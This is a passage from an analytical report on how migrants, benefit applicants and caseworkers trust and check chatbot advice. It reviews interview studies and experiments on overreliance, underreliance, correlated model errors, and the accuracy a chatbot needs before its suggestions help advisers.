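The scripted user in the study by Nepal and colleagues refused, preferring to keep talking to the chatbot. A migrant may refuse for more practical reasons. In some countries, service providers must report rape and sexual violence to the police, and Spencer and Masboungi describe how this keeps away survivors who don't want a criminal case. A client without a residence permit may also fear that talking about her husband will get her deported.

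Repeating a hotline number does not address that fear. The chatbot can ask what worries her and explain who would read the conversation, whether that person has a duty to report, and which services are independent of the immigration authorities. The organisation has to find out these facts for each service it refers people to, because a language model may invent them.

It also has to avoid promising too much. The Kenya Red Cross describes its chatbot, ChatCare, as confidential, but Spencer and Masboungi found that its terms rule out any guarantee of complete data security and tell users not to share sensitive information. A client who discloses abuse because of such a promise takes a risk she doesn't know about.

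If she still says no, the chatbot can give her information to use on her own and mention the offer again later. Some organisations allow or require staff to step in against a client's wishes when a life is in danger. An organisation with such a rule should tell the client about it before she starts to write, in a language she reads well.

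## How clients decide whether to trust and check an answer

Suppose a man in Espoo gets a letter in Finnish, which he can't read, from the immigration office. He uploads a photograph of it to a chatbot, which tells him in Persian that he has 30 days to appeal, but the letter says 14. No adviser sees the conversation, so he has to catch the mistake himself. He can accept the answer, search the web, ask a second chatbot or try to reach a person.

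Interviews with migrants and benefit applicants help explain why people choose one of these options over another. Experiments are better evidence of whether checking works, though their participants came from other groups.

### What clients say about trusting chatbots

For *Migrants’ Perceptions of AI-Driven Chatbots in Public Services*, Zahra Hosseini interviewed eight Iranian migrants in Finland, aged 27 to 64, in Persian. She also recorded comments from a chat group of 32 migrants, not all of whom joined the discussion. Migrants who had used public service chatbots were generally unimpressed. A woman who had lived in Finland for nearly 20 years said the chatbots often sent her to staff instead of answering.

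Many used ChatGPT instead. One man who spoke no Finnish scanned official letters into it to have them translated and explained. A woman who spoke Finnish well used it to make sense of complicated laws. Regular users said they checked what it told them. One searched Google, and the man who scanned his letters compared one chatbot's answer with another's. People in the chat group had noticed that similar questions sometimes got different answers, which made them wary.

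One participant trusted a chatbot more if it came from the organisation they needed to contact. Another, who had had a bad experience with a public employee, trusted chatbots more than people to handle sensitive matters because she thought chatbots were less biased. An official chatbot might reassure the first client but do little for the second.

Nourian and colleagues found similar habits among international students in the United States. Of the 60 who answered the survey, 56 had used conversational AI while adapting to the country, and 48 of those had used it for practical matters such as visa restrictions and paperwork. In the 14 interviews, students described managing a household, a degree and a job search with nobody to help. One turned to AI first because it answered in 5 to 10 seconds. Another worried that a person would get annoyed at having to explain something several times.

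These students also had doubts. One called ChatGPT a "people-pleaser", and another wished it were as reliable in Farsi as in English. Some compared its answers with sources they trusted. When an answer looked wrong, others opened a new chat, switched to another chatbot or told the first one to stop making things up. But people who use a chatbot because they have no time are unlikely to spend long checking its answers. For practical matters, the students' intention to keep using AI averaged 4.22 out of 5, while their satisfaction averaged 3.78. High usage is therefore weak evidence that clients find the answers good.

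In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied what young migrants want from conversational AI through individual workshops with young migrants and interviews with AI practitioners, public sector workers, policy experts and social scientists. Both groups expected the technology to help young people connect with the host culture before they move, explore their home culture and bring the two identities together. The researchers warn that cultural bias and unmet expectations could get in the way. A client who expects a chatbot to understand her background may mistake a stereotype for informed advice. But the study covers hopes and possible uses, so it can't show whether young migrants would check such an answer.

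The clearest example of unchecked trust comes from benefit applicants in the United States. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people on a Reddit forum about SNAP, all of whom had received at least one rejection. During an hour-long video interview, participants asked questions of a chatbot that the researchers had built from GPT-4o and an official policy manual. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to express uncertainty and warned participants that it could be wrong.

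Five of the ten people accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them. Another said they would check by looking for the official website and phoning the SNAP office. The same person liked the chatbot because it saved an hour on hold, but checking the answer would take roughly as long.

One applicant said a caseworker had lied in their file by recording an income of tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant considered AI neutral by comparison, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience.

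### What such small samples can show

Interviews like these can show that a habit exists and why people have it. A service's designers might not have guessed, for example, that a client would choose a chatbot to avoid annoying an adviser. But the interviews can't show how common a habit is. Even if the ten SNAP applicants had been a random sample, five out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 19 to 81 per cent of all applicants. Small samples can also miss a habit entirely. If one migrant in ten checked answers in a particular way, a random sample of eight would include no such person 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸).

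None of the samples was random. Hosseini's interviewees all came from Iran. The American students were mostly doing postgraduate degrees and rated their English highly, and nine of the ten SNAP applicants had a bachelor's or professional degree. A refugee who reads with difficulty in any language may behave differently from these participants and might be unable to check a web page.

People also overstate how much they check. Someone who says "You should always make sure" in an interview may not have checked an answer about a letter concerning a residence permit. To learn what people do, researchers have to give them wrong answers and record how they respond.

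### What people do when the chatbot is wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people recruited online six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Three answers were right and three were wrong, and the researchers randomly varied which ones. Half of the design concerned tone, with some participants getting a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!"

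Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories. Afterwards, participants rated their general trust in chatbots and their familiarity with seven AI-related items, a measure the researchers call chatbot literacy.

| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
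|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | More accurate | Less accurate |
| More chatbot literacy | No significant difference | More accurate |
| Warm tone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| More familiar with the topic, by own account | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Thought the question was hard for a chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |

People who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was wrong. With a wrong answer, the odds of answering correctly were about 30 per cent lower for each additional standard deviation of trust, and about 50 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation of literacy. Simply telling clients to trust chatbots less would reduce overreliance (following wrong answers) but increase underreliance (rejecting correct ones).

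People who felt familiar with the topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because its answer resembled something they had heard. This matters for migrants who have lived in a country for years. A client who remembers that a friend had a 30-day deadline may find the chatbot especially convincing if it also says 30 days.

In the experiment, a warm tone had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, but it made them more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong. Both can be true because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm one), so the experiment compared two friendly chatbots. A counselling service has good reasons to be kind to its clients, but less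 reason to have a chatbot sound enthusiastic when it answers a question about a deadline.

The most discouraging result is that whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no significant difference to whether participants checked its answer. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 participants opening web pages other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 for none. People with more trust in chatbots checked less often, and those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot checked more often.

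Many participants said they relied on intuition and checked an answer when it sounded wrong. Intuition is of little help with legal answers, because an answer can address the question well and still be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 language models without web access. Answers that scored higher for addressing the question tended to score lower for correctness, with a rank correlation of −0.46.

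In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and used a common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a search was likely to turn up support for the mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that searching is useless. The deadline in the Finnish letter is much easier to check, because the number is printed on the page. But a frightened client with a letter in an unfamiliar language has a harder task than the participants, who were reading about plants and tigers and two thirds of whom had a university degree.

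### Why a good model can still leave users with wrong answers

An organisation choosing a chatbot will probably look at the model's test scores, but in an experiment led by the University of Oxford, such scores were a poor guide to what members of the public got right when using the model. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

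Given the full descriptions, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. Users left out important symptoms and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

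*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had online workers answer 396 test questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of a chatbot. Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. The gap fell to 9 points when people used the chatbots straight away, and to 5 when they first attempted the question themselves. A city that paid extra for GPT-4o would have improved its users' accuracy by much less than 25 points.

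The researchers then examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up giving a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. Users could have ignored good advice in only 36 per cent of these conversations, because the chatbot never gave the correct answer in the rest. It gave a wrong answer in 21 per cent and no clear answer in 43 per cent. In most of the conversations, the user had not passed on the question as written. Users often asked something related but vaguer, and left out information needed to solve the problem.

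The asylum seeker in Ireland who left out her application date could get the wrong tribunal's address in the same way. If she looked it up, she would find it on an official page, because it is the right address for somebody else's case.

People also improved on the chatbots. When participants answered first on their own and then with AI, 54 per cent of their wrong answers became right and 10 per cent of their correct answers became wrong. They sometimes spotted a mistake in the chatbot's reasoning, more often with the weaker model. A client who knows her own history can do the same if the chatbot states the facts it has assumed. For example, she can correct "You applied after 12 June" even if she has never heard of the two tribunals.

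Neither experiment studied migrants, and the models tested are now outdated. Newer models may ask for missing facts more readily. But the results are a reason to test a service with real clients. Chang and colleagues also had a language model play the user. Its results greatly overestimated how well people would do, because it didn't make human mistakes. Training it on real conversations brought its results closer to those of people. The simulated clients of Public Benefits Bench may have raised its scores in the same way.

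### Asking a second chatbot

Some of the migrants and students checked one chatbot with another. They could do this cheaply, at any hour and without knowing Finnish, but the check is less useful if both chatbots make the same mistakes.

Suppose each gives a wrong answer to 20 questions out of 100. Suppose first that their mistakes are independent and that whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The second column of figures below keeps this error rate but assumes that both are wrong on 10 questions.

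| Out of 100 questions | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 4 | 10 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 20 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 4/68 = 5.9% | 10/80 = 12.5% |

In both cases, an answer that two chatbots agree on is more likely to be right than an answer from a single chatbot, which is right 80 per cent of the time. But in the second case, one agreed answer in eight is still wrong, and two chatbots have now told the client that he has 30 days.

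Real models are closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, which answered questions with more options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

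The table somewhat overstates how often agreed answers are wrong, because two chatbots that are both wrong don't always give the same answer. If their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, the share of agreed answers that are wrong falls from 12.5 to 7.9 per cent (6/76) in the overlapping case. But a legal deadline often has one obvious wrong answer, such as the usual period, and both chatbots may well give it.

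Checking an answer with a chatbot from a different company helps a little, because models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Clients can't see such similarities, and two apps with different names may run on the same model.

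A client who pastes the first chatbot's answer into a second one and asks whether it is correct is using the second as a judge. Kim and colleagues found that when models used their own answers to grade other models, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they shared. It is better to upload the letter to the second chatbot and ask the original question again. If the client describes the letter from memory and leaves out the same detail both times, two good chatbots can give the same wrong answer.

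Disagreement is more informative than agreement, but it doesn't show which chatbot is right. In the table, the first chatbot is right in half of the disagreements, so a client who switches to the second answer gains nothing on average. He should treat the disagreement as a reason to look at the letter or contact an adviser, and he can show the adviser both answers.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives only limited support for the habit of consulting other AI sources. People who tended to do this were more accurate across all six questions, and the researchers recommend it as a way to verify answers. However, the association was not statistically significant when they analysed only the questions the chatbot got wrong. Participants were also no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. People who consult several AI tools may simply be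 better at finding answers.

### Links, plain wording, training and official labels

Clients ask for links. The students wanted to see where an answer came from, and one SNAP applicant wanted the chatbot to "tell where in the regulations it is". But people may not open the links. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot gave working links with both right and wrong answers, and these links made up only 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that participants visited. A web search button next to the chatbot may have drawn people away from the links. Even so, a service can't count links as a check unless it knows that clients use them.

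A reference can also be wrong. In the test by Manrique and colleagues, only about half of the legal provisions that models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. Those models had no documents to search. A chatbot that retrieves official pages can at least link to a page that exists.

A more useful design would put the source sentence it relies on directly below the answer, in the original language and in translation, with the date of the page and the group the sentence applies to. For an uploaded letter, the chatbot could highlight the line it took the deadline from. The man in Espoo can't read Finnish, but he can see whether the number in that line is 14 or 30. If he still isn't sure, he can show the line to a neighbour or an adviser.

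Plain wording helps clients act on an answer. The experts who advised Jo and colleagues recommended that the SNAP chatbot write for a reading age of about ten or eleven without dropping any necessary detail. One applicant said the chatbot's explanation was far clearer than the two sentences in the rejection letter. But plain wording doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people found information more credible, and had more trouble detecting its errors, when it came as a conversation instead of static text. Shortening an answer can also remove the condition that decides the case, such as the one about student permits missing from Tara's answer on citizenship. An organisation should therefore test both whether clients found an answer clear and whether they can say who the rule applies to.

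The evidence for AI literacy training is promising but indirect. Yazan and colleagues measured people's existing AI literacy with questions after the task and did not test any training. People with higher scores may also have differed in other ways. They were no more likely to check an answer, so their advantage probably lay in how they judged what they found. A course that only tells people to always check would not teach that judgement.

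A short lesson for migrants could use the kind of letter they receive themselves. Participants would practise giving the chatbot their permit type and dates, asking which missing facts could change the answer, and checking every deadline against the letter. They should see correct answers as well as wrong ones, since seeing only mistakes might teach them to reject every answer. Much of this is what Safarov calls administrative literacy, which advisers already teach when they explain which office handles what. Testing whether the lesson works would require a trial in which some clients take it and others wait.

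Official labels are the simplest measure and the easiest to misuse. They can help a client tell an agency's chatbot from an imitation, and one SNAP applicant felt safer with a web address ending in .gov or .org. But another would have been more comfortable with a chatbot from a university or local food bank than with one from the state or federal government. A student interviewed by Nourian and colleagues feared that the immigration police might obtain what she typed, and a government logo is unlikely to calm that fear.

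A label also raises trust without making the answers more accurate. Ireland's asylum office backed Erin, which still directed people to the wrong unit. If the pattern in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues holds for migrants, the clients who trust such a chatbot most will be the least likely to find the correct answer when the chatbot is wrong. An agency should put its name on a chatbot only after people who know the rules have tested its answers. It should then state on the label what the chatbot can answer, when somebody last checked its information, and how to reach the office about a particular case.

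## Whether advisers notice when the AI is wrong

Suppose a 45-year-old man in California who has no disability asks an adviser whether his bus fares to medical appointments can raise his food assistance. The adviser asks a chatbot, which replies that clients can deduct these fares from their income. That is true for people who are disabled or at least 60, but not for him. He doesn't know the rule, so the adviser has to notice that the answer doesn't apply to him.

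Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how often advisers catch such mistakes, with questions much like this one.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for SNAP and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 questions based on common mistakes in official SNAP records. Each question included a short description of the client and four or five possible answers. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two specialists who had audited SNAP cases confirmed each answer. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other help.

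Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were writing it, although the researchers had prepared it in advance. They collected answers from two OpenAI models and, with the specialists' help, chose the most helpful correct answer to each question. For 35 questions, they also chose the most plausible wrong answer. By mixing correct and wrong suggestions, they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 per cent (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100 per cent. The results therefore don't depend on how good the models of 2025 were, and advisers using newer models, which make fewer mistakes, still have to notice the ones that remain.

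| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76.3% |

Guessing would have given 20 to 25 per cent accuracy. The questions were deliberately hard, and caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work, so 49 per cent is not their usual accuracy.

Even the worst chatbots raised the average by 8 points. But this average combines questions with correct suggestions and questions with wrong ones. For the 35 questions that had a wrong version, the paper also reports the two cases separately:

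| Questions | Without a suggestion | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Caseworkers working alone answered three quarters of the easy questions correctly, but fewer than a third when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Many of them would have given the client the correct answer if they hadn't seen the chatbot's suggestion.

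### How accurate the AI must be to help

These figures make it possible to work out when suggestions start to do more harm than good. Gosciak and colleagues don't make this calculation themselves. If the chatbot is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

adviser accuracy = *a* × (accuracy after a correct suggestion) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy after a wrong one)

The suggestions help if the result is higher than the adviser's accuracy without them. The break-even point is therefore:

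*a* = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong suggestion) / (accuracy after a correct suggestion − accuracy after a wrong one)

For the easy questions, this is (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81 per cent. The next table shows the break-even point for each group and the effect of a chatbot that is right 70 or 90 per cent of the time.

| Questions | Break-even point | Effect at 70% correct | Effect at 90% correct |
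|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | −6 points | +5 points |
| Medium | 56% | +8 points | +20 points |
| Hard | 17% | +29 points | +40 points |

The thresholds differ so much because advisers have more to lose on questions they can already answer. On an easy question, a correct suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one takes away 45, so offsetting one wrong suggestion takes more than four correct ones. On a hard question, one correct suggestion offsets almost five wrong ones.

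The calculation assumes that caseworkers follow suggestions equally often however accurate the chatbot is. This is reasonable within the range the experiment tested, because the researchers found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. But 17 per cent accuracy is far below that range. An adviser who saw five wrong answers out of six would probably stop reading them, so the figure shouldn't reassure anyone considering a very poor chatbot.

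The 81 per cent is also a rough estimate because it comes from only four questions. The researchers sorted questions by how well the caseworkers without suggestions had answered them, so a question could count as easy partly because those few people had guessed well. This makes the loss look somewhat larger than it is.

An average improvement doesn't show that a chatbot is safe. A chatbot that was 70 per cent accurate would have raised the caseworkers' overall score while making their answers to easy questions worse. In migrant counselling, the easy questions may include the usual appeal period, which an experienced adviser knows by heart. To find the accuracy below which a chatbot makes its own advisers' answers worse, a service could test them on questions with known answers, giving no suggestions for some and correct or deliberately wrong suggestions for others.

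### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers also rejected 27 per cent of the correct suggestions on the 35 questions, and almost a third on the hard ones. A correct suggestion counts as rejected here if the caseworker then chose a wrong answer.

As a result, better chatbots improved the caseworkers' answers less than one might expect. The best group of chatbots was right about 98 per cent of the time on average, but caseworkers using them scored 76.3 per cent. Had they accepted every suggestion, they would have matched the chatbots' accuracy. On hard questions, they reached only 65 per cent even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". People's accuracy starts to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot is right about 80 per cent of the time, and the gap becomes pronounced above 90 per cent.

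The word "plateau" may overstate how flat the results are. In the paper's own analysis, a straight line fits them slightly better than a division into low, medium and high quality, with each additional point of chatbot accuracy adding a little over half a point to the caseworkers' accuracy. The 3-point difference between the two best groups is also small enough to be due to chance. The experiment does establish that there is a large gap between the chatbot's advice and the caseworkers' answers.

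The researchers suspect a lack of trust but didn't test this. The suggestions gave no source, so a caseworker who doubted one had no way to check it and could reasonably stick to their own answer, even if it turned out to be wrong.

### Why caseworkers did not adjust to the chatbot's quality

Ideally, advisers would accept most suggestions from a good chatbot and few from a bad one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. The caseworkers did not meet either standard very well.

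After the test, caseworkers estimated how many of the chatbot's suggestions had been correct. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with its real accuracy, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. On average, they thought about 76 per cent of the suggestions were right. How often a caseworker had agreed with the chatbot earlier in the test was a good predictor of whether they would agree again. This helps explain how the group could rely on the chatbot both too much and too little, because someone who accepts about seven suggestions in ten, whatever their quality, will accept many wrong ones and reject many correct ones.

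The caseworkers had been in the job for about four years on average, and those with more experience did not do significantly better with the chatbot's suggestions. Apart from the chatbot's actual accuracy, the best predictor of a high score was a high opinion of the chatbot. Caseworkers working alone were right about half the time, roughly as often as the worst chatbot, so following the suggestions usually helped. Advisers who know their subject better would gain less from following them.

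Caseworkers found it especially hard to notice a wrong suggestion when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as in the bus fare example. On four such questions, they got 33.1 per cent of answers right without a suggestion and 6.9 per cent right after a wrong one. Tara made this kind of mistake about five years of residence in Ireland, and the officials who reviewed its answers missed it too.

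One possible reason the caseworkers didn't adjust is that they weren't told during the test when the chatbot had been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of such feedback in a series of experiments. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the assistant persuaded people in the fifth.

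When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with a good record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one with a bad record 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the one that had always been right 38 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record made no difference unless people could see it.

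In at least the first of these experiments, the participants were students, and the assistants, unlike an ordinary chatbot, had instructions to argue for a particular answer. But advisers are often in the same position as the participants who got no feedback. A refusal may arrive months after the conversation, and a client who has lost a benefit because of wrong advice may never come back to say so. Using a chatbot for longer may therefore not teach an adviser when to distrust it.

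### What the caseworkers' test left out

The experiment measured whether caseworkers could spot a mistake from what they already knew. At work, they can also look things up or ask someone. About 45 per cent said they used Google more than once a day to answer clients' questions, while 26 per cent said they asked somebody in person that often and only 10 per cent said they opened a policy manual that often. Because the experiment ruled out these sources, it probably made wrong suggestions look more harmful than they would be in an office where people have time to check.

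The multiple-choice format may have had the opposite effect, because the right answer was always on the screen and a caseworker who doubted the suggestion only had to recognise it. In a real conversation, she would have to think of it herself. The format also makes chatbots look better. The researchers tested a real chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for public services, on the same 89 questions. It got 85 per cent right when given the options and 76 per cent when it had to write its own answers, often because those answers focused on irrelevant details.

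The experiment also had no live client. A client can correct a wrong assumption or mention something that makes the adviser think again, but a waiting client also puts the adviser under pressure. The caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. Since the 37 seconds included reading the suggestion, they probably spent less time thinking about the client's details when they had one.

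Midway through the test, 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed an attention check, a question that told them to choose an answer they would not normally choose. Their inattention does not explain the results, because their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the others, and those who passed were just as easy to mislead. After a wrong suggestion on an easy question, only 23.9 per cent of the attentive group's answers were right. Counting only this group raises the break-even point for easy questions from 81 to 86 per cent.

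The results are harder to apply to migrant counselling. Most of the caseworkers helped clients in Spanish or another language other than English, but only 4 of the 89 questions were about citizenship or immigration status. The researchers also used the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find, and advisers would notice more obvious mistakes more often.

### The chatbot in everyday use

The experiment was modelled on Nava's chatbot, but the chatbot gives advisers more information than the prepared suggestions did. According to Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*, it quotes the passages it relies on so that caseworkers can verify the answer while on the phone with a client.

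*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 per cent of those who had access used the chatbot, and they sent it an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher where staff took an active part in training and managers kept reminding them of the tool, and at offices that handle many new clients quickly. Too few people answered the final survey to show clearly whether the chatbot made the caseworkers' job less of a burden.

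The case study's headline is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy "by an average of 40%". Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a library entry for the full report, repeats the figure and presents it as a result of the experiment and the pilot together. The figure comes from the experiment, where caseworkers saw prepared suggestions instead of using the real chatbot. It is also a relative increase. Average accuracy rose from 49 to 70.4 per cent, which is about 21 more correct answers in every 100, and 21 is a little over 40 per cent of 49.

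The average also combines chatbots of very different quality. The straight line fitted to the experiment's results gives a gain of about 21 points for a chatbot that is right 85 per cent of the time, as Nava's chatbot was on multiple-choice questions, and about 16 points for one that is right 76 per cent of the time, as Nava's was when it wrote its own answers. A 16-point gain would still be a considerable improvement, but the pilot did not show that caseworkers achieved it with real clients.

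Chen and colleagues also say that newer staff gain the most, but the published experiment doesn't establish this either. It found no significant link between years of experience and accuracy among caseworkers who saw suggestions, but their accuracy alone doesn't show how much the suggestions helped them.

The low use in the pilot is a kind of underreliance that the experiment couldn't measure, because its suggestions appeared automatically. In Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), caseworkers who used the chatbot liked its speed and visible sources, and some used it to double-check steps before advising a client. Others forgot about it because they only checked benefits once or twice a month. Some wanted local information it didn't have, such as nearby shelters, and some worried that its rules were out of date and asked for a date on every answer.

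Some caseworkers also didn't open the chatbot because they felt they already knew the answer. This was sensible if they were right, because the experiment suggests that a chatbot has little to add on questions advisers can answer well, and can do considerable damage. But people who are wrong can also feel that they know, and we can't tell from the pilot's usage figures which caseworkers were right.

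### Community health workers in India

Advisers in a very different setting also accepted many wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, who advise families about pregnancy, vaccination and childcare. All were women, most had no university degree, and they averaged 15 years in the job. In August 2024, each looked at pictures of four short chatbot conversations and decided whether she would follow the advice. About half of the answers were wrong.

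In routine, clear-cut cases that their training covered, such as when to give a particular vaccine, the health workers followed 84.7 per cent of the AI's correct answers and 58.7 per cent of its incorrect ones. They were better than chance at telling the two apart. In cases where the official advice was hard to carry out, such as when a family opposes a hospital birth, they followed 61.7 per cent of the incorrect answers.

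The way the chatbot presented itself strongly affected whether health workers followed its wrong answers. The researchers wrote four versions of each answer, all with the same advice. One was neutral, one cited what most health workers in the area did, one told a story about a colleague, and one spoke for the health department. In clear-cut cases, the health workers followed 90 per cent of the wrong answers from the storytelling version, but only 9.1 per cent of those from the health department version. They also liked the storytelling version best and the health department version least.

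These percentages come from very few answers, about 18 of 20 and 1 of 11 when calculated back from the published figures. But the pattern was the same in the harder cases, where the workers followed all the wrong answers in the colleague's voice and 7.1 per cent of those in the official voice.

The interviews suggest why some health workers missed the chatbot's mistakes and others caught them. The chatbot told one health worker that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and was confused, but the chatbot added that a colleague at her own health centre had given the same advice, so she assumed it was a new rule. Another said she found the mistake because the answer's official style made her slow down and compare it with what she knew.

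Wadhwa et al. don't regard the workers as gullible. It makes sense to trust colleagues, who usually know what is possible in a village. The workers extended that trust to the chatbot, although no colleague had vouched for its advice. The same risk applies to projects such as the one in Espoo, where researchers have proposed using AI to pass on what advisers have learned from earlier cases. If an assistant tells an adviser what her colleagues usually do, she may accept it without checking, so the case it refers to must be real and the colleague's advice must have been right.

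The official voice reminded these women of their training, which gave them something to compare the answer with. A new adviser, or a client without that training, may simply believe the answer, so the finding doesn't mean that every chatbot should sound like a government office. The study also used pictures instead of a working chatbot, so it can't show whether the effect would last once the official style became familiar.

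### A case where staff corrected the AI

The most encouraging evidence comes from Colorado, where state employees called adjudicators decide who gets unemployment benefit. If a claimant and the former employer disagree about why the job ended, the adjudicator sends them further questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. Eight adjudicators worked on past cases, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 sets of questions.

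Advisers usually edited the tool's draft. They used it unchanged 22 per cent of the time and discarded it 1 per cent of the time. Reviewers who didn't know how each version had been produced clearly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's own. The researchers conclude that there was no evidence that advisers relied on the tool too much or too little.

The task was easier than the one in Los Angeles. A follow-up question has no single right answer, and an adjudicator can see from the case file whether it misses the point. To check an answer about a benefit rule, an adviser has to know the rule already or look it up. The researchers also didn't plant any mistakes, so the study shows that adjudicators read and improved the drafts, but not how many errors they would have caught. The adjudicators also had no backlog, and their agency had chosen them for the trial.

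All the editing took time, and adjudicators were only 4 seconds faster on average with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality of their questions didn't improve significantly either. All eight still rated the tool as useful. Like the caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy, this suggests that an organisation shouldn't rely on staff opinions to find out whether an AI tool is working.

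The exception was two adjudicators who said that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers had rated their questions below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the difference disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to generalise from, but the result fits the pattern in Los Angeles, where correct suggestions helped most on questions that people couldn't answer on their own.

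### Which mistake costs more

The researchers disagree about which problem to solve first. Gosciak and colleagues think the much larger problem is that advisers don't use correct suggestions, assuming that chatbots continue to improve. Wadhwa and colleagues think following wrong advice is worse. A health worker who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. If she rejects a correct one, she can still rely on her training, supervisor and colleagues, so the patient is no worse off than without the AI.

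The number of mistakes supports the first view. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions like the 35 in the experiment and gets 90 right. At the rates the researchers found, caseworkers would reject about 24 of the 90 correct suggestions. On the 10 questions with wrong suggestions, they would answer about 2 correctly, compared with 4 if they had worked alone. Caseworkers would therefore lose about 24 correct answers by rejecting correct suggestions, and about 2 because of the chatbot's mistakes.

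But these numbers don't reflect how serious each mistake is. Whether rejecting advice is safe also depends on how good the adviser is without it. On the hard questions, caseworkers working alone were right only 22.4 per cent of the time, so a client whose adviser ignored a correct suggestion was usually left with a wrong answer.

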